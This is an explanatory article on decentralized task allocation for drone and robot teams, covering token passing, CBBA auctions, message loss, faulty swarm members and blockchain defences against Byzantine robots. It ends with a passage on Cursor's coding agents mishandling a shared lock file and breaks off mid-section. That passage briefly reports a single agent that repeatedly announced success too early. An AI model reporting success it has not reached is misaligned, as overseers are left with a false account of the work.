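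A token is also lost if the drone holding it crashes. If a drone crashes while carrying the token for place 5, no other drone may search place 5, and none of them detects the loss. Losing an airspace token does more lasting damage. If a region has three tokens, each crash of a token holder permanently removes a third of the region's original capacity, and after three such crashes no drone can enter.

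This matters for search munitions, which leave the team when they complete their task. Xu notes that subteams change when members fail, and the neighbours of a lost drone would at least know its part in the plan. If they knew it was gone, they could treat the task as open and issue a new token. But Xu doesn't explain how they would find out, for instance through heartbeats, or which drone would be allowed to replace the token. The simulator had settings for team member failure and lost messages, but none of the reported experiments varies either. Resources in the simulator could not be lost.

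Radio loss can destroy a token without harming any drone, and the risk grows with every pass. If each pass has a 1% chance of failing and the drones don't retry, a token that makes 50 passes has a 39% chance of being lost. The token is the only copy of the task, so losing it does more damage than losing one bid in an auction, which usually leaves other bids to choose from.

A drone that passes on a token and receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the token arrived, just as an auctioneer cannot tell whether an unanswered award did. If the drone resends the token to another neighbour in case it was lost, and the first one did get through, two drones each hold a token for place 5 and treat it as the only one. Xu's definition forbids agents to duplicate or resend a token. In theory this prevents duplicates, but it also means that a lost token is never replaced. *An Integrated Token-Based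 Algorithm* does not discuss this choice.

Whether to resend a token that may be lost depends on the kind of token. Resending is sensible for place 5, but a fourth token for a region with room for three drones could cause a collision, so it may be better to leave some airspace unused until someone has confirmed that the old token is gone.

Physical robots can create duplicate tokens even when communication works. A robot has to decide from a noisy camera image whether the ball it sees is the one a teammate has already reported, whereas simulated tasks come labeled. In *Task assignment with dynamic perception and constrained tasks in a multi-robot system*, Farinelli (2005) concluded that methods developed for software agents need significant extensions to handle the resulting conflicts. The extended method ran on AIBO robot dogs, but the measurements came from a simulator. In *Assignment of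 Dynamically Perceived Tasks by Token Passing in Multirobot Systems*, Farinelli tested token passing in simulation and on real robots that had to collect scattered objects, each of which required two robots.

### Handing the settings to a neural network

A token system has many settings, including the starting threshold, how fast the threshold falls, how many passes a token may make and how many neighbours each agent has. The best values are hard to work out in advance because thousands of tokens affect one another's routes.

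The team's performance depended much more on the number of neighbours each agent had than on precise estimates of how closely tokens were related. When Xu randomly varied these estimates by up to 30%, the team's reward and message count changed by much less. Teams did better with four neighbours per agent than with two, but with more than four, most of the networks could do worse because each neighbour sent fewer tokens to learn from. When every agent was linked to every other, the team sent more than 100 times as many messages as on a grid and earned very little reward.

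Scerri, Xu and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges in Building Very Large Teams*, acknowledge that the settings need tuning for each scenario. They trained a neural network to model how the settings and the environment together affect performance. A human operator can use the network to configure a team quickly or to adjust the settings as conditions change during a mission.

This lets the team adapt, but only if someone can see how the whole team is doing and send new settings to every drone. Xu suggests gathering team-wide averages, such as remaining fuel, with messages that travel from drone to drone. Listing every drone visited would make these messages too long, so some drones get counted more than once and the average can be inaccurate.

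Later work moved some of the tuning back to the robots. Okamoto, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Allocating Spatially Distributed Tasks in Large, Dynamic Robot Teams*, gave robots new rules for accepting tasks that take into account how a new task fits with the ones they already have. These rules far outperformed a simple version of LA-DCOP. The robots also adjusted their own selectivity, based only on what they could observe themselves, to get the best performance from the available bandwidth.

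## Auctions among UAVs and the chain of reassignments they can set off

A drone that receives a task token accepts or refuses it without checking whether another drone could do the task better. In an auction, the drones compare scores first. This usually produces better assignments, but one new bid can overturn several earlier bids.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), a widely used auction for drones. CBBA is designed for fleets in which each drone communicates only with nearby teammates, and it has no auctioneer. Every drone bids, keeps its own list of which drone is winning each task, and compares that list with its neighbours' lists.

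### Bidding for a bundle

CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks it plans to do. The drone's bid for a task is the most that the task would add to the score of its route, after trying the task at every position in the route. Among the tasks where its bid beats the best one it has on record, the drone adds the task with its highest bid to the bundle. It then recalculates its bids with the longer route and repeats until the bundle is full or it can win no more tasks. The bundle keeps tasks in the order the drone added them, which may differ from the order in which it will fly to them.

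In the second phase, each drone sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task, the name of the bidder, and the time of its latest information about each teammate. A drone that learns of a higher bid for one of its tasks gives up that task and every task it added to its bundle afterwards.

A drone that loses a task also gives up the tasks it added later, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that the lost task was on its route. Suppose place 3 was already on its route when it bid for place 4. Its bid was based on what place 4 would add to a trip that included place 3. Without place 3, the drone could reach place 4 sooner, so the old bid is wrong. The bids it made before adding place 3 are still correct, so it keeps those tasks.

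The drone then bids again. Its bundle is now shorter, so its new bids are often higher, and it may outbid a teammate for a task it could not win before. That teammate then has to release tasks too, so one loss can set off a chain of reassignments.

### One new bid and five tasks

In this invented example, three drones share five tasks. The table shows what each task is worth to a drone that does nothing else. Each task already in a drone's bundle lowers the drone's next bid by 10, because the drone will reach the next task later.

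| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90 | 80 | 75 | 20 | 60 |
| Drone B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| Drone C | 95 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Drone A starts with tasks 1, 2 and 5, which it added in that order with bids of 90, 70 and 40. Drone B starts with tasks 3 and 4, with bids of 60 and 45. Neither can outbid the other on any task. Drone C then comes into radio range of both, receives the current list and bids 95 for task 1. Each drone sends its list to the other two once per round.

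| Round | New bids | What happens when the lists arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C bids 95 for task 1 | A loses task 1 and releases tasks 2 and 5 |
| 2 | A bids 80 for task 2, 65 for task 3 and 40 for task 5 | B loses task 3 and releases task 4 |
| 3 | B bids 55 for task 4 and 42 for task 5 | A loses task 5 |
| 4 | None | Nothing changes |

A ends up with tasks 2 and 3, B with tasks 4 and 5, and C with task 1. Three of the five tasks have moved to a different drone, and each of the other two went back to the drone that had released it. C's single bid led to five more bids and six releases, and the drones sent 12 messages.

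The team's total score rises from 305 to 337. If only task 1 had moved, from A to C, the total would have been 330, so the other two reassignments added only 7 points between them. The scores also don't account for drones having to turn round in mid-air.

### What CBBA guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, CBBA always reaches an assignment without conflicts. Buckman, How and Choi explain in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* that a central "greedy" planner would produce the same assignment by repeatedly accepting the highest remaining bid from any drone for any task.

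The proof starts with the highest bid. No other drone can beat C's 95 for task 1, so task 1 is settled once every drone has heard that bid. A's 80 for task 2 is then the highest remaining bid, so task 2 settles next. If a bid takes *D* rounds to cross the network, the first *n* tasks settle within about *n × D* rounds. A team with 50 tasks and a network three links across might need about 150 rounds.

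The total score is at least half of the best possible, but greedy choices can lose almost half. Suppose drones A and B can do one task each. A scores 10 for task X and 9.9 for task Y, while B scores 9.9 for X and nothing for Y. A wins X with the highest bid, B gets Y, and the team earns 10 points. The opposite assignment would earn 19.8.

Both guarantees depend on diminishing scores, meaning that adding a task to a drone's bundle never makes another task more valuable to it. Two neighboring places on a distant hill break this condition. A drone already flying to one can reach the other with almost no extra travel, so it raises its bid for the second place. A bid that seemed unbeatable may then lose, and settled assignments can reopen.

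The network must also be connected, so that information from any drone can eventually reach every other drone. If it splits in two, each half can work out a conflict-free assignment that covers every task, and the team may then do every task twice. Reconnecting the halves exposes the duplicate commitments all at once, and each one can cause drones to release tasks.

Choi and colleagues showed that CBBA produces conflict-free assignments even when drones have inconsistent information about the world, because the drones compare bids and not the facts behind them. A drone with a bad map may win a task it is poorly placed to do, but only one drone will have won that task once the drones' lists agree. In the robot soccer method, by contrast, one set of outdated scores was enough to send B and C to the same place.

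This protection does not cover disagreements about which tasks exist or which are already finished. If A and B report the same sighting of the hiker as two tasks, CBBA will assign both. A drone that hasn't heard that a teammate searched place 5 may still go there.

### When bids go missing

Suppose A's message in round 2 fails to reach B. A has taken task 3 with a bid of 65, but B's list still shows its own 60 as the highest bid, so both are committed to the task. If the drones send their full lists every round, the mistake probably won't last. Even if half of all messages are lost, there is only a one in eight chance that A's next three attempts all fail. C may also relay A's bid to B.

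CBBA's second phase is a form of max-consensus, in which agents compare values until they all know the highest. *Convergence Time Distributions for Max-Consensus over Unreliable Networks* (2026) notes that temporary disconnections can significantly delay or disrupt this process. A delay can be as bad as a failure for a team in flight, because two drones may both reach task 3 before their lists agree.

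Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* that constant repetition can also congest the network and cause the losses it is supposed to repair. In their version, a drone sends its list only when a bid or winner on it has changed. This cuts messages by up to 52% and keeps CBBA's guarantees. In the five-task example, the drones would send 7 messages instead of 12.

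This saves messages by leaving out repeats, which would have made up for a lost message. If neither teammate receives A's round 2 message, A has nothing new to send, so B can keep flying towards task 3 until another message reveals the conflict.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) measured how badly lost messages can affect ACBBA, a version of CBBA for robots that do not act in synchronized rounds. Their ACBBA robots also sent only changes. Four simulated robots stayed still while they divided ten targets, and they had up to 500 rounds of messages to agree. Lott and Honary called an allocation viable if every target appeared exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same for more than ten rounds.

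With perfect communication, all 100 trials reached a viable allocation and 98 reached a stable one. When each message had a 50% chance of being lost, 35 trials reached a viable allocation and 9 reached a stable one. In the other 26 viable trials, the robots found a plan without conflicts and then changed it. The median computing time rose from 87 to 619 milliseconds.

Two of the methods that Lott and Honary tested stayed stable in all 100 trials at every level of message loss. In one, DMCHBA, each robot calculates the whole team's assignment for itself, as in robot soccer. The robots started with identical information, so they needed no messages to agree. But once they began moving, some reports of finished targets were lost, and the robots made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per mission across the tests with poor communication.

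ACBBA also did much better in moving missions than the stationary trials suggest. Its robots reallocated targets as they moved and removed those that they or their teammates had visited. Averaged over all the tests with poor communication, its busiest robot travelled 26.9 steps, about 10% further than the busiest robot under the best method.

Longer bundles make lost messages more harmful. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran the same kind of team through 300 missions with each of several bundle limits. With perfect communication, ACBBA robots that could hold up to 12 tasks travelled 19% less in total than robots that held one task at a time, because they could plan efficient routes. When 25% of messages were lost, total travel rose by 20% with a limit of one task but by 65% with a limit of 12.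 Lott and Honary attribute the difference to long bundles leaving more outdated commitments to resolve.

The bundle limit that minimised total travel fell from 12 tasks to 2. A team that kept the old limit travelled 14% further than it needed to, and its busiest robot travelled 30% further. Shortening the bundles is therefore an easy precaution against a poor radio link, but it loses some of the savings from planning ahead when the link is good.

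The right auction also depends on the quality of communication. Otte and colleagues compared six auctions in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, and one called G-Prim did relatively well when communication was poor. G-Prim generalizes an older auction that estimates the length of robots' routes by building a branching network of tasks outwards from each robot.

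### Churn from noisy scores

Even if every message arrives, drones can keep changing course because they calculate their bids from noisy sensor readings. Suppose a drone can fly to place 5, with a true value of 52 points, or place 6, with a true value of 50. Its estimate of each value has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and it recalculates both every few seconds from fresh readings. It will rank the two places wrongly 32% of the time. If it always heads for whichever place looks better, it will change course about nine times in 20 recalculations.

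When a drone in a CBBA team changes its choice of tasks, it also makes a new bid, which can force teammates to release tasks. In the earlier example, B outbid A for task 5 by only 2 points, so a small error in either drone's score could have left the task with A.

Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, in *Real-time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, extended CBBA to make it less sensitive to sensor noise and reduce churn in flight paths. The simplest filter is an average. If the drone averages its last four readings of each place, it ranks the places wrongly 17% of the time instead of 32%, but it is slower to notice real changes. If place 6 suddenly becomes better than place 5 by as much as it used to be worse, the drone doesn't rank place 6 above place 5 until the third new reading.

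Another remedy is a penalty for switching. If the drone changes course only when the other place looks at least 6 points better, the chance that it abandons the better place at any one recalculation drops from 32% to 3%. But a drone already flying to the worse place then takes about six recalculations on average to correct itself, compared with one or two without the penalty.

The best penalty depends on how noisy the readings are and how fast the world is really changing. A more elaborate planner adjusts its penalties during the mission based on how much the plan has recently changed, so it can filter out rapid fluctuations and still follow slower trends.

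### Replanning less of the mission, or less often

When a new task appears, the team must decide how much of its existing plan to reopen. Buckman and colleagues compare their version of CBBA, which reopens the last few tasks in each bundle, with two earlier versions, one that reopens nothing and one that reopens everything. The table applies their formulas to ten drones with 50 tasks and a network three links across. The round counts are rough upper limits.

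| What the team reopens | Rounds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: drones bid only for the new task | 3 | A drone with a full bundle cannot take the new task, even if it is the closest |
| The last task in each bundle | 30 | Most of the old plan stays, even if the new task has made it inefficient |
| Every task | 150 | One new task can change the whole plan |

The drones must reopen the tasks they bid for last. Those have the lowest bids, so the agreement on the rest of the bundle still holds and no drone can overturn it. Reopening tasks at random could leave the team unable to settle on a plan without conflicts. The limit of 30 rounds applies only if the team had fully agreed on its old plan and reopens the lowest bids across the whole team. If each drone instead drops its own last task, it may release one that the central greedy planner would have assigned first, which can lead to a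 full replan.

Buckman and colleagues calculate how many tasks a team can reopen by dividing the time allowed for a response by the time a message takes to cross the network. If each round takes 0.2 seconds and the network is three links across, a message takes 0.6 seconds to cross it, so a team with six seconds can reopen ten tasks. Involving fewer drones can shorten the distance messages have to travel, but it also excludes some drones that might have been good candidates.

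Dividing the team has a similar effect. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes Dong, Liu and Mai's variant of CBBA, which groups a swarm into geographical clusters and splits the problem between them. If each cluster runs a separate auction, a cascade of reassignments can't spread from one cluster to another, but a drone just outside a cluster can't bid for a task inside it, even if it could get there first.

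Fast agreement matters most for tasks with a deadline, because even an ideal assignment is useless if the deadline passes while the drones are still bidding. *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, by Ponda, Redding and colleagues, extended CBBA to tasks that are available only during a set time window, and to drones with different abilities and fuel costs.

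The team can also wait and deal with several new tasks together. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated four robots that had to visit 50 places, 42 of which appeared during the mission. They tried announcing each new place immediately, in batches of two, four or eight, or in batches of four with a maximum wait of ten seconds. Batching reduced both the number of times the robots replanned and their total computing time in 31 of 48 comparisons. It increased both in 11 others, so making fewer announcements does not always reduce replanning.

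Batching added the most delay when new places were rare. If one appears about every 13 seconds, the first in a batch of four waits about 40 seconds for the other three, and the average wait is 20 seconds. Lott and Honary measured an extra delay of 20 to 24 seconds before a robot reached a new place. The ten-second limit reduced this delay considerably. With HIPC, a method in which each robot plans for its teammates as well as itself, the average time to reach a new place was 14 seconds with immediate announcements, 34 with batches of four and 21 with the limit.

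Waiting can even save time if the robots have slow processors. In four test missions on a small microcontroller, batches of four cut HIPC's computing time by 60% and the average delay by 39%. On a much faster computer, the same missions took longer with batching.

Slow calculations can also stall a team. No messages were lost in these simulations, but 59 of the 750 ACBBA missions on the faster computer ended because the robots had stopped making progress. When Lott and Honary set the calculation time to zero, so that no robot had to wait for its own calculations, every mission finished. While a robot is calculating, its teammates keep moving and bidding, so its answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

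### When the highest bidder crashes

A drone's bids can stay on the other drones' lists after it crashes. If C crashes on the way to task 1, its bid of 95 is still the highest on everyone's list. A can't beat it, so no drone does task 1, even though every message has arrived and all the lists agree.

CBBA's lists record when each drone last received information about the others, so a team could treat an old timestamp as a missed heartbeat and delete C's bid. A would then add task 1 to the end of its bundle with a bid of 70, and no other task would have to move. As with a lease, C may only be out of range, so a shorter timeout gets the task done sooner but makes it more likely that two drones will do it.

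Some robots cannot count on hearing from their teammates. The University of Maryland's *New algorithms for multi-robot systems in low communication situations* describes two methods by Bapat, Bora and colleagues that ensure the team eventually completes every task, even if some robots are destroyed. The robots need to know how many were on the team at the start, and they benefit from any messages that get through. To guarantee completion with no messages and any number of losses, each robot has to assume it may be the only survivor. If the radios fail but all four drones searching for the hiker are still flying, each may end up searching all six places.

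## Robot swarms held back by one faulty or mistaken member

When a drone crashes, its teammates can delete its old bids once they have heard nothing from it for long enough. A drone that only partly works is harder to handle, because it still sends the same signals as a healthy one. A swarm is a large decentralized team of simple robots that react only to what is near them. One faulty robot in a swarm can hold back all the others or spread a mistake among them, even though designers often count on the swarm's numbers to make up for individual breakdowns.

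### Stuck in place but still signalling

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined the ways a robot could fail in a swarm that travels to a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. The robots don't know their own positions. Each one regularly broadcasts its presence and a list of the neighbours it can hear. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and no more than two or three of its other neighbours can still hear the lost robot, the robot that lost contact turns round. This rule keeps the swarm together without a leader.

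Winfield and Nembrini considered six kinds of fault and five things the swarm has to do, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. They assumed that only a few robots, under 5% of the swarm, had the fault. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects. In all six serious cases, the swarm needed to move, but a robot's motors or control software had failed, leaving it stuck in place with its radio still working.

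A stuck robot that still broadcasts its presence anchors the swarm, because its neighbours treat it as a member and turn back when they start to lose contact with it. A robot that loses all power does the swarm the least harm, because it goes silent and the others steer round it like any other obstacle.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), tested a swarm of ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that sense one another by flashing infra-red lights. An e-puck that hasn't had to dodge a neighbour for 2.5 seconds turns towards the flashes around it. Robots that can see a beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view of it is blocked by others, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. The method needs at least five robots to work.

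The experimenters disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them. Each figure is an average over ten runs, except that the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the runs with two disabled robots.

| Disabled robots | Time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One, completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two, completely dead | 453 seconds |
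| One, motors dead but still flashing | 879 seconds |
| Two, motors dead but still flashing | 1,279 seconds |

Two dead robots delayed the swarm by about two minutes, while a single anchor delayed it by about nine. In the six successful runs with two anchors, up to three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones when the rest of the swarm got free.

### Why adding robots made the swarm less reliable

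Suppose a swarm of *N* robots needs at least *k* of them to work. If each robot has a chance *r* of still working after a given time, the chance that enough of them do is

*P = Σ C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ*, summed from *i = k* to *N*.

Bjerknes and Winfield set *r* by assuming that a robot runs for an average of eight hours before it fails, based on a two-year record of 13 robots of other makes. For a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, the formula predicts about 100 minutes of reliable operation. Adding robots would seem to extend that time, since the swarm would have more to spare.

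But this version includes only the working robots and leaves out the drag from the broken ones, which gets worse as the swarm grows. A swarm of *N* robots moves at a speed proportional to 1/√*N* and has a diameter proportional to √*N*. On average it has to travel half its diameter to leave a broken robot behind, so the time this takes is proportional to *N*. In the trials with one anchor, it was about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm.

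More robots can fail during that time. Ten e-pucks always got clear of one anchor but not always of two, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm needs at least 90% of its robots working. The table gives the results of their formulas for four swarm sizes.

| Robots | Time to get clear of one anchor | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Chance of staying within the limit |
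|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 | Under 1% |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the expected number, because there are twice as many robots and each has twice as long to fail. Expected failures exceed the limit at about 35 robots. If broken robots always failed completely, the same calculation would give about 165 robots, using the 387 seconds from the trials and a limit of two failures in ten.

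Making each robot more reliable helps more than adding robots. If each robot ran for an average of 24 hours before failing, instead of eight, a swarm could grow from 20 robots to 70 and still be about 90% reliable.

The figures are rough because the model treats every breakdown as the worst kind and extrapolates from ten robots to swarms several times larger. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that one counterexample is enough to disprove the general belief that swarms are robust and scalable by default. Their conclusion should apply to any swarm in which failures can start to outpace recovery as the swarm grows.

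Winfield and Nembrini had reached a similar result with a cruder model, in which the swarm fails if even one robot becomes an anchor or if every robot fails completely. If *p* is a robot's chance of becoming an anchor and *d* its chance of failing completely, the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is *(1 − p)ᴺ − dᴺ*. With *p* at 0.1% and *d* at 10%, a swarm is most reliable with only three or four robots. A swarm of three is 99.6% reliable and a swarm of 100 about 90%. The model is too pessimistic, since ten e-pucks always escaped a single anchor, and it ignores the minimum number of robots the job requires. Winfield and Nembrini present the result with a "health warning" but still conclude that designers should concentrate on preventing motor failures.

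A simulation's assumptions can also determine its result. In *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026), simulated robots explore an area, and a formula makes them fail more often in larger groups. A single robot covers more ground than a group of any size, but the formula gives a lone robot a failure rate of exactly zero, which favours it in the comparison.

### When the others don't depend on the broken robot

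Bjerknes and Winfield limit their claim to tasks that need several robots to interact. If each robot can do the job alone, the swarm may lose little more than the work of the robot that breaks down.

In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated robots carrying resources back to a base in two situations. In the first, ten robots worked in an open arena and knew their own positions. They collected a median of 10 items each when none were faulty, and when 60% had failing motors, the healthy robots' median was 11. In the second, the robots could find their way only by keeping a chain of contact with the base. When 60% had failing sensors, the healthy robots' median fell from 10 to 5, because some were stranded when a link in the chain failed.

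O'Keeffe found that switching off half-broken robots creates obstacles, even though it turns the harmful kind of failure into the harmless kind. Robots took longer to get past a switched-off teammate, so they were more likely to break down beside it and enlarge the obstruction. In narrow corridors, switched-off robots could block the way completely.

O'Keeffe instead sent robots home for repair while they could still drive. In 10 of 11 comparisons using the same automatic fault detector, robots collected at least 64% more under this approach than when faulty ones were switched off. Most of the advantage disappeared when robots were switched off at the ideal moment, which means much of the benefit came from being less sensitive to the detector's timing.

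A fault test that removes robots can miss the ways a faulty robot holds back the rest of the swarm. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that a swarm reassigned its search and rescue roles after losing some members. The failed robots in its tests took no further part in the work, which is closer to losing a robot than to having a faulty one hold back the others.

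### A wrong report that a thousand agents believe

Bad information can spread much further through a swarm than the pull of a stuck robot. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, give the example of a GPS signal that comes and goes among obstacles. The resulting errors pass from robot to robot as they estimate their positions, and no robot shows a clear sign of failure. In their method, each robot receives the leader's messages by a main route and a backup, and switches routes if the two versions differ. They tested it on formations of 20 robots with a fault-free leader.

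Many large teams have no reliable leader to check against. In *An Investigation of the Vulnerabilities of Scale Invariant Dynamics in Large Teams*, Glinton, Scerri and Sycara (2011) simulated 1,000 agents that had to decide whether a single statement was true. Only 50 had sensors, each right 55% of the time. The rest relied on an average of four neighbours each.

An agent tells its neighbours whether it believes the statement, disbelieves it or is undecided, but doesn't pass on its evidence. A listener therefore cannot tell whether two neighbours reached their conclusions independently or both got them from the same sensor. The listener updates its confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Once its confidence passes a threshold, it adopts a conclusion and tells its own neighbours, which may lead some of them to adopt it too. Glinton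 and colleagues call this chain a cascade.

The important setting is trust, the probability an agent assigns to a neighbour's conclusion being correct. Suppose agents start undecided and adopt a conclusion when they are more than 80% confident in it (a threshold invented for this example). With trust at 55%, an agent needs seven more reports for a conclusion than against it. With trust at 70% it needs two more, and at 85% it needs only one more.

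If trust is too low, most agents never hear enough to decide, and if it is too high, the whole team copies the first agent to reach a conclusion. In this example, an agent whose sensor is right 55% of the time would reach a wrong first conclusion about one time in five, and the whole team would then be wrong too.

Earlier work by the same group found that teams were most accurate at a particular intermediate level of trust. At that level, most cascades are tiny, but a few spread through the team. The chance of a cascade of *c* agents is proportional to *c*^(−3/2), so a cascade of 100 agents is a thousandth as likely as a cascade of one. The small cascades give conflicting conclusions time to cancel out before a large one brings the team to a decision.

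The 2011 paper shows that this setting also makes the team easy to mislead. Just before a correct conclusion spreads through the team, many agents are one message away from accepting it, but nearly as many are one message away from accepting the opposite (33% and 25% in the calculation for a randomly linked network). A little false information at that point can cause the wrong conclusion to spread first.

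A single false sensor reading at a random moment almost never misled the team, but one at the most sensitive moment misled it in 63% to 95% of runs, depending on the network. An isolated glitch is therefore unlikely to do much damage. A permanently faulty agent is more dangerous because it will still be sending false reports when the sensitive moment arrives.

Glinton and colleagues tested teams in which some agents ignored all evidence and always spread the wrong answer. When these faulty agents were a randomly chosen 10% of the team, fewer than half of all agents reached the right conclusion in two of the three kinds of network. In the third kind, which had a few highly connected hubs, about 60% did. But when the faulty agents were the best-connected 1% of that network, fewer than 10% of all its agents reached the right conclusion. Glinton and colleagues still see an advantage in this kind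 of network, because its hubs are few enough to monitor closely.

The best level of trust fell slightly as the number of faulty agents rose, so a team tuned when every agent worked would be too trusting once some agents failed. *Efficient Opinion Sharing in Large Decentralised Teams* (Pryymak, Rogers and Jennings, 2012) presented a method that adapts to the network. Under this method, 80% to 90% of agents formed the correct opinion, compared with 60% to 75% under an earlier one. It improved accuracy even when only half the team used it.

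Talking to fewer teammates may help too. In an article for The Next Web (2021), researchers describe a robot swarm that had to choose the best option in a changing environment. When news of a better option reached everyone at once, the swarm could keep its old choice. It adapted better when robots shared the news one by one.

### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo tried to limit a faulty robot's influence without needing a person to find it. "Byzantine" is the usual term for a robot that departs from its intended behaviour because of a fault or malice.

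In one experiment, up to 24 physical robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what percentage was white. The correct answer was 25%. Each robot kept its own running estimate and could communicate only with robots within 10 centimetres. The Byzantine (faulty or malicious) robots always reported 0%. An ordinary motor fault could produce the same report, since a robot whose wheels spin in place on a black tile detects only black.

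The robots kept their accounts on a blockchain, a shared record of which every robot holds a copy and which they extend by agreed rules. Each robot had credits, which Strobel and colleagues call crypto tokens (they have nothing to do with the task tokens that Xu's drones passed around). The system worked as follows:

1. A robot pays 40 credits to submit an estimate.
2. Once there are as many estimates as robots, a program on the blockchain averages them to get the swarm's first answer.
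3. In later rounds, the program rejects any estimate more than 20 percentage points from the current answer and averages the rest.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 credits back and share the credits of those whose estimates the program rejected.

If the program rejects 3 of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots gain about 9 credits each. Every robot also receives a basic income in payments of 20 credits, which lets it take part at the start. These payments become exponentially rarer, so a robot that keeps submitting rejected estimates soon can't afford to submit more.

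With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine Byzantine robots among the 24, it stayed below 2.2 points, whereas a plain average of 15 correct estimates and nine zeros would be off by about 9 points. The swarm took longer to settle on an answer as the number of Byzantine robots rose. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting only five times with physical robots and 20 times in simulation.

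The published cut-off doesn't by itself explain why the program began rejecting the false reports. If six of the 24 robots report 0% and the rest report about 25%, the first average is about 19%. A report of 0% is within 20 points of that average, so the program should accept it. Strobel and colleagues say that the false reports lowered the answer at first and then lost influence, but they don't explain what raised the average enough for the rejections to begin.

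### What the protection requires

The method needs an honest majority, because Strobel and colleagues' robots accept whatever most of the swarm agrees on. It also needs a fixed list of members, since otherwise one robot could pose as several and outvote the others. The robots must meet often enough to keep their copies of the record matching. They add blocks of entries at least 15 seconds apart, which is fast enough for counting tiles but too slow for steering.

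The robots must also measure the same thing and compare their answers as numbers. This was easy on a floor that never changed. Where conditions change, the program would have to discard old estimates, or a robot that correctly reported something new could lose its credits for disagreeing with the rest.

Even on the unchanging floor, two honest, working robots in one simulated run sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer credits than the other honest robots over the next ten hours. A robot that lied more carefully could also keep its credits while slowly pulling the average in one direction, by staying just inside the 20-point limit.

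The program rejects unusual estimates, which works well only if the robots' mistakes are mostly independent. If a design flaw gave most of the swarm the same faulty sensor, the robots with accurate readings would run out of credits. The penalty also affects only a robot's reports. A robot with dead motors and no credits would still be in the way and, in a swarm like the e-pucks', would keep flashing.

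## Coding agents that forgot to release their locks

Strobel and colleagues' robots shared a record, and software enforced the rules for changing it. Language-model agents at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, also shared a record, but it was an ordinary file, and nothing stopped them from breaking the rules for using it.

The agents' job was to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, wrote two company posts about how the team's design changed: *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and a longer sequel, *Towards self-driving codebases*. Lin began with a single agent, which lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Lin then started several agents by hand on separate pieces. This was faster, but the results were little better because the agents couldn't communicate with one another.

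Lin next ran a team that could organize itself. The whole team ran on one large computer, and Lin logged every message and command, so bad radio links did not cause the failures that followed.

### Twenty agents and one lock

All the agents had equal status. Each one read the shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent was supposed to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task. Lin reports several ways this went wrong. The effects in the right-hand column are inferred from how locks work.

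| What agents did | What it can do to the team |
|---|---|
| Held the lock too long | Everyone else queues |
| Forgot to release it, or failed while holding it | Nobody can claim a task until someone removes the lock |
| Tried to take a lock they already held | An agent can end up waiting for itself |
| Changed the file without taking the lock | One claim can overwrite another, so two agents do the same task |

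Even when the locks worked correctly, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would without waiting, or one to three according to the second post.

Those figures give a rough estimate of how long the agents held the lock. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *f* of the time it spends on a task, and only one agent can hold it at a time, the team can never do the work of more than 1/*f* agents. A limit of two or three agents therefore means that each agent held the lock for between a third and a half of its working time, and that adding a twenty-first agent would only have made the queue longer.

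An ordinary program can lock a file, change a line and release the lock within milliseconds. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a language-model agent may hold a lock for minutes because it generates text between reading something and acting on it.

Lin found that more prompting didn't help. Neither post mentions trying leases, which would have freed the locks of agents that forgot or failed. But a lease can't stop an agent from writing to the file without a lock. Preventing that requires software that can refuse the write, which Lin tried next.

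### Letting a write fail instead of making agents wait

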